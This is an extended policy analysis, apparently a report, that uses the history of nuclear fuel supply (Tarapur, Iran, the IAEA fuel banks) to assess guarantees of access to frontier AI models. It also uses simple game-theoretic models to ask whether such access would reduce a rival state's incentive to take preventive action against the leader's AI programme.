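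India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, set out his government's position on 29 April, in a debate recorded in Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). He said that the agreement had the force of a treaty because both governments had completed their constitutional procedures, and that a US law of 1978 could not alter it retroactively. India would continue the agreement on its original terms or discuss ending it, but would not accept new conditions.

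Both sides had a good legal argument. In American courts a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty, so officials could not lawfully ship the fuel once the condition applied. Under international law, a state generally cannot use its own legislation to excuse breaking a treaty. The United States could therefore obey its own law and still break its agreement with India. When a member of parliament suggested going to the International Court of Justice, Rao said India did not want to take the matter to any court, so no outside judge ruled on the dispute.

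Some Americans thought India was at fault. India claimed that after 1993 it could use plutonium from Tarapur's fuel for any purpose. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) argued that this claim already breached the agreement and so entitled the United States to suspend deliveries. This argument relied on the agreement rather than the 1978 Act, but it came after American deliveries had stopped.

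The United States had a serious reason to cut off supply. India had shown that it could make a nuclear explosive and would not allow inspection of all its facilities, and continued supply might have led other countries to believe they could conduct a test without consequences. But the 1963 agreement did not make fuel for Tarapur depend on what India did elsewhere. The cut-off would have been much easier to defend if the two governments had agreed in advance that a nuclear explosion would end supply.

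A treaty guaranteeing access to AI would have the same weakness, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from changing the law. A clause requiring compensation would at least put a price on such a change.

### France takes over

In July 1982, Washington proposed a compromise in which France would supply the fuel in place of the United States and the rest of the 1963 agreement, including inspection, would stay in force. India agreed because it wanted the fuel and the original terms, and France had no equivalent of the 1978 Act.

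Rao told the upper house in October that France had no objection to reprocessing but now wanted some inspection to continue after 1993, a condition India had already refused from the Americans. Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear Fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) also records a complaint that India had waited years for French fuel for another reactor. France and India settled later that year, and France supplied Tarapur until the agreement expired. China and Russia each sold fuel for Tarapur afterwards.

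The United States never outright refused India fuel. An application that India's agent filed in September 1981 was still pending in December 1986, when the NRC (1986) wrote that the State Department had recommended denying it.

Tarapur kept running throughout, although at reduced output for part of the time. India could also bargain with its used fuel, because its scientists had developed a substitute fuel containing plutonium. Cutting off the uranium therefore risked encouraging India to reprocess its used fuel, which Washington wanted to prevent. A country that loses hosted access to an AI model has no comparable by-product to bargain with.

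### The fuel clauses of the 2007 agreement

The United States and India tried again after President George W. Bush promised full civil nuclear cooperation in July 2005. They agreed on the text of a new agreement in July 2007, and it came into force in December 2008. The House, which had voted 298 to 98 against exporting the Tarapur fuel, approved the new agreement by 298 to 117, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

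Article 5 of the agreement appears to respond to Tarapur. The United States said it would work to give India reliable access to fuel from firms in several countries. It would also support an Indian *strategic reserve*, a stock of fuel large enough to guard against interruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors, and join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA. If supplies still failed, the two governments would call together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them. The agreement also provided for India to take unspecified "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stopped.

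A lifetime reserve would greatly strengthen India's position. If a reactor needs 20 tonnes of fuel a year, a reserve of 20 tonnes gives its operator an extra year to find another supplier. The reactor could run for 30 years on 600 tonnes, and a threat to stop deliveries would hardly matter.

Congress objected to India building a fuel reserve large enough to last a reactor's lifetime. The Hyde Act of 2006, which allowed the president to make the nuclear agreement with India, said that any reserve should be commensurate with reasonable operating requirements. Neither the Act nor the agreement gave a number of years, but "reasonable" suggests much less than a lifetime. The Act also said that its special exemptions for India would end if India tested another nuclear device. If American supply stopped under American law, the United States was to try to prevent other countries from supplying India.

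That last policy is in tension with a promise to gather other suppliers after an interruption. They are compatible if the promise covers commercial or technical failures and the policy covers a nuclear test, but the agreement does not make this distinction. Congress repeated the limit on the reserve and the policy on other suppliers in the 2008 law approving the agreement. President Bush told Congress that the fuel assurances were political commitments that the agreement did not make legally binding. India maintained that the agreement's text governed the two countries' obligations to each other.

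These disagreements have mattered less because India found other suppliers. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from some of its rules at the request of the United States. India signed agreements with France that month and with Russia in December. By March 2012 the French company Areva had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium, while American companies had not yet begun nuclear trade with India, partly because they feared liability for accidents under Indian law. The exemption was probably the most useful thing the United States gave India, because it let India buy from others and Washington could not easily revoke it alone.

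### Iran's history and Iran's argument

Iranian officials often cite three episodes as proof that a country needs to enrich its own uranium. The events support them only in part.

In the mid-1970s the Shah's government bought an indirect share of about 10% in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment project in France, and lent it $1 billion. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled much of the country's nuclear programme and stopped its payments to Eurodif. Iran later asked for enriched uranium from the plant, and France refused. The two countries disputed the loan until they settled in 1991, and Iran never received any of the fuel. Iran can fairly say that owning part of a foreign plant did not secure its supply, although it had pulled out of the arrangement first.

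A German company stopped building a power station at Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, in 1979 after Iran stopped paying. Iraq bombed the site during the Iran-Iraq War, and West Germany would not let the company return. Russia agreed in 1995 to complete the reactor. It began delivering fuel in December 2007, after long delays, and has fuelled the reactor since it joined the grid in 2011.

Iran's strongest complaint is about the American-supplied research reactor in Tehran. The United States stopped supplying fuel for it after the revolution. Argentina provided replacement fuel in the early 1990s, and when that began to run low in 2009, Iran asked for more. France, Russia and the United States offered new fuel in exchange for most of Iran's low-enriched uranium. The talks failed, and each side blamed the other. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% itself, which brought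 it much closer to weapons-grade material.

None of this shows that insecure supply was Iran's main reason for enriching. Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret, and when outsiders exposed it in 2002, Russia was already under contract to complete Bushehr. A government with other aims can still cite a real grievance to justify its programme, which makes it hard for foreign officials to tell how much of the programme the grievance explains. A state that wanted its own frontier AI for military reasons could similarly cite the American cut-off of June 2026.

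## Nuclear fuel banks as a guarantee that does not rest on one supplier

India's trouble at Tarapur came from relying on one government to keep approving its fuel. A fuel bank gives that decision to a third party, which holds a stock of enriched uranium and publishes the conditions for releasing it. A customer whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can apply to the bank and, if it meets the conditions, buy enough uranium to keep its reactor running while it looks for another supplier.

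In a framework that the IAEA's Director General proposed in 2007, the bank is meant to be the last of three protections. According to the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), a customer relies first on the ordinary market. If that fails, other suppliers step in under backup commitments that their governments have promised not to block. The customer turns to the bank only if those commitments also fail.

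### The IAEA bank in Kazakhstan

The bank began in September 2006 with an offer of $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, on the condition that governments gave another $100 million and the IAEA took the steps needed to set up a reserve. The United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to 25 million euros, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. NTI extended its two-year deadline three times, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. The IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010.

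Filling the bank took nine more years. The IAEA had to agree terms with Kazakhstan, build a store at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the country's east, and buy 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, its largest single purchase. That is typically enough for one full core of a large reactor or three routine reloads, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. The IAEA owns the uranium, and the donors' money should cover the running costs until 2036.

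The bank is less independent of the big suppliers than its ownership suggests. Kazakhstan has no coast, so the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China. The French company Orano sent its share of the uranium by ship to Russia and then by train to Kazakhstan. The rest was Kazakh uranium that a Russian plant had enriched. If Russia closed its railways to the bank, the IAEA would have to use the route through China.

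A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a nuclear power plant and it can't get uranium from the market, another government or anyone else. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection. The IAEA's latest annual report on inspections must have found that the country diverted no declared material, and the Board must not be considering any problem with inspections there. According to the IAEA, the Director General decides whether a request meets these criteria and only has to keep the Board informed.

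These rules exclude the two countries with the best-known grievances about fuel. India does not accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear facilities. Iran was ineligible for a similar Russian reserve when it opened, because the Board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

The inspection rule also gives the Board some indirect power, because a country under inquiry could not buy fuel until the inquiry ended, even if its government was honest. Harvey argues in *From Theory to Reality* that a false accusation would fail because a majority of the Board could reject it. That protects a country with enough friends on the Board, but even a fair inquiry could take longer than a reactor operator can wait.

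The buyer pays the IAEA's cost of restocking in advance, so if a crisis doubles the price of enriched uranium, the buyer pays double. The buyer may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.

### Who can refuse to release fuel

Russia opened its own reserve first, in December 2010, at Angarsk in Siberia. It holds 120 tonnes of uranium. Customers pay for the uranium they buy, and Russia covers all other costs. As at the IAEA bank, the IAEA's Director General decides on requests. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that the Board does not vote on individual requests because its members may include the states that cut the customer off, and those states might try to block the sale.

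Russia has promised to issue the export papers promptly when the IAEA's Director General asks for uranium. It then delivers the uranium to the port of St Petersburg, where the IAEA takes ownership and immediately passes it to the buyer. Until then the stock is on Russian territory, and the IAEA could do little except protest if Russia broke its promise. The reserve therefore protects buyers well against an American cut-off but poorly against a Russian one.

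The United States fully controls the American Assured Fuel Supply. It set aside 17.4 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its military surplus and diluted it into about 290 tonnes of reactor-grade material. It kept about 230 tonnes as the reserve and sold some of the rest to pay for the work. *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Nikitin, 2012) reports that a foreign buyer would have to go through its American supplier, with the appropriate licences. If the reserve had existed in 1980, an Indian operator would have had to request fuel from the same government that was delaying its shipments.

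Two other schemes are meant to assure supply without a stockpile. Under the British scheme, a supplier state, a recipient and the IAEA sign an agreement alongside an ordinary fuel contract, with a copy of the export licence attached. Once the IAEA's Director General confirms that the recipient meets the usual inspection criteria, the supplier state must issue the licence and leave it in force. The Six Country Concept, proposed in 2006 by France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States, would have the IAEA help a customer find a new supplier.

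| Arrangement | Who decides | Grounds for refusal | Who could still block delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank | Director General | Uranium is available elsewhere, or inspections have raised a problem | Kazakhstan, or the countries along the route |
| Angarsk reserve | Director General | The cause is commercial or technical, or inspections have raised a problem | Russia |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | US government | Other suppliers are available, or the buyer fails American non-proliferation conditions | US government |
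| British guarantee | Supplier state, after the Director General's check | The buyer fails the check, or the supplier's international obligations or published export standards require refusal | Supplier state |
| Six Country Concept | IAEA, then the new supplier | The cause is commercial or technical, or the buyer enriches uranium or refuses wider inspections | Any new supplier's government |

The British exception for "published export licensing standards" is broad because the term includes domestic law. A new statute like the American one of 1978 would qualify. The published regulation that the Commerce Department cited in June 2026, when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, probably would too. The agreement also lasts three years at most, and the parties settle disputes by negotiation unless they all choose another method. The agreement would mainly stop a government from blocking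 a shipment without giving any legal reason. Harvey adds that a supplier's refusal after the IAEA had cleared the customer would look plainly political, which may deter some governments.

### The record so far

The operator of the IAEA bank said nobody had asked for uranium from the bank since it opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of any country drawing on it or on Angarsk.

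Russia did not stop nuclear fuel exports to put pressure on Europe during the war in Ukraine, as it had done with gas, according to OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports* (2026), although the war looked like the emergency fuel banks were built for. Russian companies provided about 15% of the European Union's enriched uranium deliveries in 2024 and met about 20% of American demand. After the United States restricted imports of Russian uranium, Russia limited exports to the United States, yet the Russian share of American supply rose again in 2025. The Moscow Times (2025) suggests that Russia held back partly because its state nuclear company, Rosatom, sells to dozens of countries and wants to look reliable, and because the United States was buying nearly half of Russia's enriched uranium exports.

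Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Angarsk, in Siberia, less attractive as a neutral store for uranium. Ukraine had bought a 10% stake in the international enrichment centre that hosts the reserve, which entitled it to a share of the output but gave it no access to the technology. That entitlement is not worth much to Ukraine while Russia is invading it.

The reserves are also too small to cover a large disruption. The three stocks together could refuel about 15 large reactors once, and about 440 reactors were operating worldwide in 2021. The IAEA bank could supply a country with one reactor for about three years, but Ukraine's 15 reactors would use it up in about ten weeks.

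### Why nobody has used a reserve

The simplest explanation is that the market works. Several companies in different countries sell enriched uranium, and a customer that quarrels with one can usually buy from another. John Ritch, who led the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, asked why governments that had all refused a country fuel would then supply it through the IAEA. In World Nuclear News' *Approval for Russia's fuel bank*, he said nobody had persuasively explained, even in theory, what political difficulty would leave a law-abiding country without a supplier.

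Ritch's question is harder to answer for a national reserve than for the IAEA bank, which already owns its uranium and does not need those governments to change their minds. But he is right that if every supplier refused a customer, it would almost certainly be after an accusation about weapons, and a dispute over inspections would disqualify that customer.

A second problem is that the banks store uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in enrichment, which reactors don't run on. Someone has to convert it into an oxide, press the oxide into pellets and build the pellets into fuel assemblies designed for a particular type of reactor. Suppose a Czech power station depended on Russian-made assemblies and Russia stopped sending them. Uranium from the bank in Kazakhstan would not help until another factory could make assemblies of the right design. The World Nuclear Association considered stockpiling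 finished fuel but warned that the many different designs could make this expensive. Japan criticised the Six Country Concept partly because it covered only enriched uranium, and proposed that the IAEA keep an up-to-date list of spare capacity for every stage of fuel production.

Many governments also suspected that the banks were a first step towards removing their right to enrich uranium. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that when the Board voted on Angarsk in November 2009, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against, and India, Kenya and Turkey abstained. A split vote was unusual because the Board normally decides by consensus. The objectors feared for their rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

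They had some grounds for it. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed a reliable fuel supply for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. An early draft of the agreement for Russia's enrichment centre admitted only countries without enrichment plants, until several governments objected, including Kazakhstan, which later agreed to host the IAEA bank.

The suppliers replied that the reserves were voluntary. The Board's resolution on Angarsk included an assurance that it would not affect anyone's rights, and Russia's ambassador to the IAEA said every country remained free to build its own enrichment plant. To win approval, supporters dropped stricter conditions, such as requiring the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

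This answers the legal objection but not the political one. Harvey, in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, agrees with the objectors that the banks' sponsors mainly want fewer national enrichment plants. Germany argued for its own proposal, an internationally owned enrichment plant, partly because a fair and neutral source of fuel would make national plants harder to justify. A government that built one anyway would break no rule, but other governments would be more suspicious of its reasons.

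### What an unused reserve is worth

A reserve can help a customer that never draws on it. Suppose a supplier threatens to withhold the next reload unless a country with one reactor changes its trade policy. If that country qualifies for the IAEA bank, it has three more reloads available, so it can refuse and still refuel its reactor. A supplier that knows this has less reason to make the threat.

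The bank's lack of orders could mean that it deterred such threats or that nobody was going to make them, and the record cannot show which. Harvey admits that the existence of a bank would not change the plans of a government that wants enrichment for prestige or weapons.

A stronger argument for keeping the reserves is their low cost. UNIDIR puts the cost of maintaining the Angarsk stock, then worth about $300 million, at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The uranium stays usable, so the owner could sell it if the reserve closed. Even a small chance of preventing one crisis, or one new enrichment programme, would justify the expense.

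### A reserve of computing capacity

The nearest AI equivalent to a fuel bank would be a data centre that an international body controls and opens to countries that lose their usual AI service. Members would agree in advance which public services qualified and how many chips each country could use.

The first difficulty would be speed, because a hospital that loses a hosted model has much less time to find a replacement than a reactor operator that loses its fuel supplier. The reserve would therefore need working connections to each member's systems and regular drills to prove that the hospital could switch over.

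Idle chips are also much more expensive than idle uranium. If $1 billion worth of chips lasts five years, the reserve loses about $200 million in value a year whether or not anyone uses it. It could recover some of this by renting the chips to researchers and companies who agree to give them up at short notice, though they would pay less for capacity they might lose.

A shared reserve works best when its members don't all need it at once. Suppose ten countries each need 1,000 chips to run their essential services, and they jointly buy 2,000, enough to fully protect any two of them. The American order of June 2026 covered every foreigner, and a similar order would leave each country with 200 chips, a fifth of what it needed. The members could buy all 10,000, but then pooling would no longer save them money.

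The location matters as well. A data centre in the United States would have the same weakness as the reserve at Angarsk, because its host could close it. Putting it elsewhere would help, but the chips would probably still come from an American company, and Washington could attach conditions to their export or stop sending replacements. An international body might reduce that risk by buying from several manufacturers and keeping spare parts. (This is a different idea from holding American chips abroad as a pledge, where the aim is to give the supplier something to lose.)

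The reserve would also need models. It could run open-weight models without anyone's permission, but to run anything better it would need a developer to hand over the weights before the dispute began.

### A sealed copy of the weights

Business customers sometimes ask a software company to leave its source code with a neutral custodian, who releases it if the company goes bankrupt. An AI developer could similarly give a custodian an encrypted copy of a model's weights and split the key among five institutions in different countries. Any three could unlock the copy together, so no single government could unlock it alone or stop the others from doing so.

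If a supplier cut a member off, the custodian would check that the agreed conditions had been met, ask the institutions for their parts of the key and run the model on the reserve's machines. The member would send its requests there and would never receive the weights. This would leave it less secure than a country with its own copy, but the supplier would have less reason to fear theft. The custodian would also have to test the copy regularly by putting the same questions to it and to the developer's service, because a faulty deposit might otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency.

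Sending weights to a foreign custodian would probably need an American export licence. The British fuel guarantee suggests issuing the licence at the start and attaching it to the agreement. Washington could still revoke it later and threaten the custodian with penalties, but the weights would already be abroad. A new shipment of uranium, by contrast, would still have to leave the supplier's territory.

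The release conditions would be harder to write than the IAEA's. A country can apply to the fuel bank only if it can't buy uranium anywhere else. Most countries can download a Chinese open-weight model at any time, so the same rule would disqualify nearly all of them unless it specified how good a substitute had to be. Angarsk also excludes disruptions with a commercial or technical cause. An AI supplier that rationed access for foreign customers could claim such a cause by blaming a chip shortage.

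An AI custodian would also have no inspection record to consult. The IAEA's Director General can look up a country's result in an annual report, while the custodian would have to judge during a crisis whether a member had misused earlier models. It would need its own reporting system long before the first request.

Safety is the hardest condition to meet. American officials said they issued the June 2026 order because Anthropic's Fable 5 had weak safeguards. A sealed copy would have had the same safeguards, so a custodian that released it might have helped attackers. A sensible rule would let the custodian release an earlier model whose risks were better understood. This would have added little in June 2026, because Anthropic's older models were still available, but it would matter if a government ordered every model switched off.

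### When the stored model is a year old

A developer would be more willing to deposit models that are no longer its best. For example, if it cut Brazil off in January 2028 and the custodian's newest copy was of a model launched in January 2027, Brazil's fallback would be 12 months old.

Stored uranium would be as useful after those 12 months as before. The model would also work as well as it did at launch, but Epoch AI's estimate of falling costs implies that customers elsewhere could by then buy the same performance for about a thirteenth of the price.

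For a hospital this might hardly matter. If the model sorted 95% of patient referrals correctly in 2027, it would sort about 95% of similar referrals correctly in 2028. Hospital staff would also have tested their instructions and software with the stored model already, while a newer open-weight model might need months of checking. Switching to the open-weight model would be more like receiving uranium that someone still has to turn into fuel than receiving a fuel assembly that already fits the reactor.

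A stored model might, however, be expensive to run, because it would need as much computation as it did in 2027, while a newer model might do the same work with far less. A reserve might therefore do better to store small, efficient models that are good enough for public services, rather than the largest ones.

A bank's security team would be in a worse position. Suppose the newest model can find 100 serious flaws in the bank's software and the stored model finds only 60 of them. An attacker with the newest model could use any of the other 40, and the bank would not know they existed. These numbers are invented, but any gap between the models has this effect. The stored model would still be worth running because the bank could repair the flaws it found.

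A long cut-off would make this worse. If Brazil remained cut off for two years, the stored model would be three years old, because the developer would have stopped making deposits. The IAEA can restock its bank from any company that sells enriched uranium, and the new uranium will be as good as the old. But a custodian could get a newer model only from another developer near the frontier, and most of those are American or Chinese.

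### Which uses a reserve could protect

A reserve with both chips and stored models could keep a tax office answering letters, a hospital sorting records and a benefits agency processing claims. Last year's models are good enough for these jobs, which are also where a sudden stop would do the most harm. The reserve could also give a government a year or two to move to another supplier without accepting whatever terms the first one demanded.

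Other uses, such as defending a power grid against skilled attackers or competing with foreign companies that have the newest models, depend on having a model about as good as everyone else's. A reserve would help with these for a few months at most. To keep Brazil at the frontier through a long cut-off, an international body would have to train new models itself. That would be closer to the enrichment plant Germany proposed in 2007 than to a fuel bank. The IAEA's Board had still not approved the German plan five years later.

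## Whether guaranteed access would reduce a rival's fear

Fuel banks protect customers from their suppliers. The most ambitious hope for AI access is that it would make a rival, in practice China, less afraid to wait, and so less likely to attack or sabotage the American AI programme before the American lead became overwhelming.

The argument that guaranteed access would reduce a rival's fear has four premises: the rival fears missing the gains from AI and falling further behind, access reduces both losses, the rival believes that access will last, and the supplier keeps no advantage large enough to revive the fear.

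### The premises and the case of China

There is good evidence that China fears a model it cannot use. In spring 2026, a Chinese think tank representative asked Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at an unofficial meeting in Singapore, and the company refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report. By July, Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests, according to sources quoted in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, described the same anxiety in August, shortly before Xi Jinping was due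 to meet President Trump.

Chinese officials worry that their banks can't use Mythos to protect themselves and that the United States could use it to break into them. Access would give the banks the tool, but the United States would still have its own copy. A request for access also doesn't prove that access would be reassuring, since a government could want Mythos to attack American systems. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, concluded that China needs to develop its own Mythos.

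The fear of economic exclusion is probably weaker in China than in countries with little AI industry. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comes close to the leading American models and costs far less. A Chinese tax office would gain little from switching to an American model, though a team defending a Chinese power grid might gain a lot.

Even full access to American models would leave a gap in compute. The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, so it could run about seven times as many copies of any model the two countries shared. As Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *Part III* of a study of security devices built into AI chips, a state with more compute can devote more of it to AI research, use the results to build better AI research assistants, and so keep pulling ahead.

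China also has little reason to expect access to last. Even Britain could not get an exemption from the June 2026 order, and a rival would presumably do no better.

Relations have improved since then, but not in a way that provides access. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November, just after the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chip exports to China, Trump and Xi met and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*).

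The premise about hidden advantages is the hardest to satisfy. A rival would have to believe that the American systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no powerful ones it didn't know about. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of compute inside the United States, which Washington would be reluctant to allow.

### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

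Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight when war is destructive and some peaceful division would usually leave both sides better off. One common explanation is that each side hides its strength or resolve. Powell shows that two states could know everything about each other and still fight, because the balance of power is about to change and nobody can make the side that gains power keep its word afterwards.

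Suppose a leader and a rival share benefits worth 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy 20% of the benefits and give the winner the rest, and each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each can therefore expect an average of 40 a year from fighting, so both would prefer to split the benefits evenly and get 50.

Now suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. The leader will then expect 72 a year from fighting and refuse any deal that gives it less, so the rival will get at most 28. A rival that cares enough about the future will fight now, while it can still expect 40 a year. The even split would still be better for both sides, but the leader cannot credibly promise to stick to it.

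In Powell's model, war is certain between sufficiently patient states if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the leader's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. The example meets this condition, because 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If war destroyed half of the benefits, no shift in power could meet it. That is one reason to doubt that a nuclear-armed state would deliberately start a full-scale war over AI.

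Sabotaging data centres would cost much less, but it might only delay the leader. Powell's model treats war as a fight to the finish, so it applies to sabotage only loosely. Leventoğlu and Slantchev object more generally in *The Armed Peace* (2007) that this kind of explanation does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. If the United States could rebuild its data centres in two years, China would soon face the same choice again, and the United States would be much more hostile.

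If access is only a reward for staying peaceful, the leader can withdraw it once the leader is strong enough. But access might also make the rival stronger, which would limit the shift in power. Suppose access kept the leader's future chance of winning at 65%. The leader could then expect only 52 a year from fighting, so the rival could get as much as 48 by waiting, compared with 40 by fighting now.

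The rival would then rely more on its own strength than on the leader's goodwill, but only if it kept that strength. If its strength came from hosted models, the leader could switch them off and raise its own chance of winning back to 90%. A rival that foresaw this would be almost as frightened as before. Repairs it had already made to its software with the leader's model would be more reassuring, because they would survive a cut-off.

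One reason Powell gives for why a promise might not bind is that one Congress cannot bind another, which was India's problem at Tarapur. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way even if no one had planned to deceive China.

### Why ordinary signals are weak

States often try to prove their good intentions by making sacrifices that a dishonest state would refuse to make. Patell and Guest give two reasons why this works badly when the state making the promise expects overwhelming power. The *power-shift problem* is that a sacrifice that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. The *type-shift problem* is that a state's intentions can change. A new president might be more aggressive, or the current one might become more aggressive once domination was within reach.

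A *sunk cost*, which the leader pays immediately whatever it does later, cannot show good intentions. Suppose Washington spent $10 billion on free AI services for Chinese hospitals. A peaceful government might do this, but so might one that planned to dominate China, since it would gain even more from a few quiet years. Patell and Guest prove this in a simple game, where any sunk cost large enough to make the aggressive government prefer an early war would make the peaceful one prefer it too.

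*Hand-tying* is more promising because the leader is penalized only if it breaks its word. It might lose its reputation or its trade with other countries. The penalty has to be larger than what an aggressive leader would gain from domination, which could be enormous. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefited. Other governments might want to punish the leader but no longer be able to.

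With a *reducible cost*, the leader gives something up at the start and recovers it by behaving well. This gives the leader a material reason to keep its promise even if nobody is willing or able to punish a breach. But what the leader stands to recover must outweigh the gains from domination.

An access guarantee is mostly a form of hand-tying. If the United States broke it, other customers would trust American suppliers less, and those suppliers would lose China's payments. The computing power supplied each month would not be an *instalment cost*, which a state keeps incurring whatever it does, because the United States could cut China off and use the chips itself. The guarantee would involve a reducible cost only if the United States also put up collateral.

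Regular deliveries could still help with the type-shift problem. Patell and Guest argue that continuing diplomacy provides fresh evidence that a state's aims have not changed. Delivering each new American model to China on the promised day would provide similar evidence, and an unexplained delay would be an early warning. However, an aggressive government would also have good reason to deliver on time until it was ready to stop.

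### An illustrative model

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how dependence and doubt affect an offer of access. A rival that waits without access expects to lose L as the leader grows stronger. Access reduces this loss by B if the leader honours the guarantee, which the rival thinks will happen with probability q. If the leader cuts off access after the rival has come to rely on it, the rival loses the full L plus a further D. A rival that takes preventive action, such as sabotage, loses K.

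Access is worth accepting if its expected benefit, qB, is greater than the expected cost of a cut-off, (1 − q)D. This happens when q is greater than D/(B + D). But the rival refrains from preventive action only if waiting with access costs less than acting:

L − qB + (1 − q)D < K

This requires q to be greater than (L − K + D)/(B + D).

Suppose a rival without access expects to lose 70 by waiting and 60 by taking preventive action, so it acts. Suppose also that access would reduce its loss from waiting by 40 if it lasts, but increase that loss by 20 if the access is revoked. Access is then worth accepting if the probability that it lasts is more than one-third, but it prevents action only if that probability is more than one-half.

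Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the leader will honour the guarantee. Access lowers the rival's expected loss of waiting from 70 to 66, but its expected loss of preventive action is still only 60. Beijing could therefore welcome an American offer and remain as dangerous as before, so its interest would not prove that it was reassured.

The result depends heavily on D, the harm from losing access after coming to rely on it:

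| Extra loss from a cut-off (D) | Access is worth accepting if q is above | Access prevents action if q is above | Expected loss from waiting with access if q is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 46 |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | 50 |
| 20 | 33% | 50% | 54 |
| 40 | 50% | 62.5% | 62 |
| 80 | 67% | 75% | 78 |

If the rival thinks the guarantee has a 60% chance of lasting, access prevents conflict when D is 20 but not when D is 40. When D is 80, the rival would do better to refuse access, because it would lose only 70 without access. A guarantee that encourages heavy reliance on American models therefore must be much more credible than one that offers occasional help.

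Access could even create a danger that did not exist before. Suppose L were only 55, so the rival would have waited peacefully without any offer. It accepts access when q is 60% and D is 20, and its expected loss falls to 39. If something like the June 2026 order then reduces q to 20%, the expected loss rises to 63, which is more than the rival would lose by taking preventive action. The rival might respond by reducing its reliance on the leader's models, but that takes time.

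The value of the access matters as well as its reliability. With L at 70 and K at 60, a guarantee worth less than 10 to the rival could not prevent action, even if the rival were certain that it would last.

The model leaves out at least one serious danger. The rival might use its access to prepare an attack and then carry it out. That would reduce K, and the offer would have to be even more valuable or credible to keep the peace.

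### Preserving a balance or protecting sovereignty

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that a leading state could make. A *balance-of-power guarantee* stops any one state from getting too far ahead. States could limit the size of the models they train, develop frontier AI together, or share access to the best models. A *sovereignty guarantee* lets the leader get ahead but restricts what it can do with its lead. For example, the leader might promise not to develop missile defences that would make another country's nuclear weapons useless.

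Leading states would much rather offer a sovereignty guarantee than a balance of power, because they could keep most of the benefits of faster progress. States that are behind have reason to prefer a balance of power, because a sovereignty guarantee can only list threats that people can foresee. If the leading state later invents an unexpected weapon, the other states will be too weak to renegotiate. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a state that is falling behind might press for a balance of power early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

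They see shared access as one way to preserve a balance of power. In the strictest version, AI chips would not run a new model for its users until the developer had shared it with certain other states. This would be hard to enforce without a trusted third party. They think it more likely that states would expect one another to share and would enforce this by other means. The owner could charge a market price for access. Other states might also receive copies that the owner could not take back, running on chips with security devices that would stop anyone from extracting the weights or removing the safeguards.

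The access Washington might realistically offer China falls between the two kinds of guarantee. It would preserve part of the balance, because China could use some of the same models, but the United States would have more compute and would probably keep its newest models to itself. Access would also protect Chinese sovereignty a little, since better-defended computers are harder to attack, but it would not restrict American weapons. China might reasonably see it as a partial version of the guarantee it wanted, with nothing from the guarantee Washington would prefer to give.

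### Fears that access cannot address

Guaranteed access would do the most to reduce the fear of economic exclusion. If Chinese companies could use the best American models at a fair price, they would be less likely to lose their foreign customers to competitors with better software. Their engineers and scientists could also work faster. The companies would benefit even if the two governments still distrusted each other, but they would lose these gains if access ended.

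Access could also help China strengthen weak cyber defences. It could use a model like Mythos to find flaws in the computer systems of its hospitals and banks before an attacker did. The protection would be incomplete if American agencies had a better model, but many attackers would not have one.

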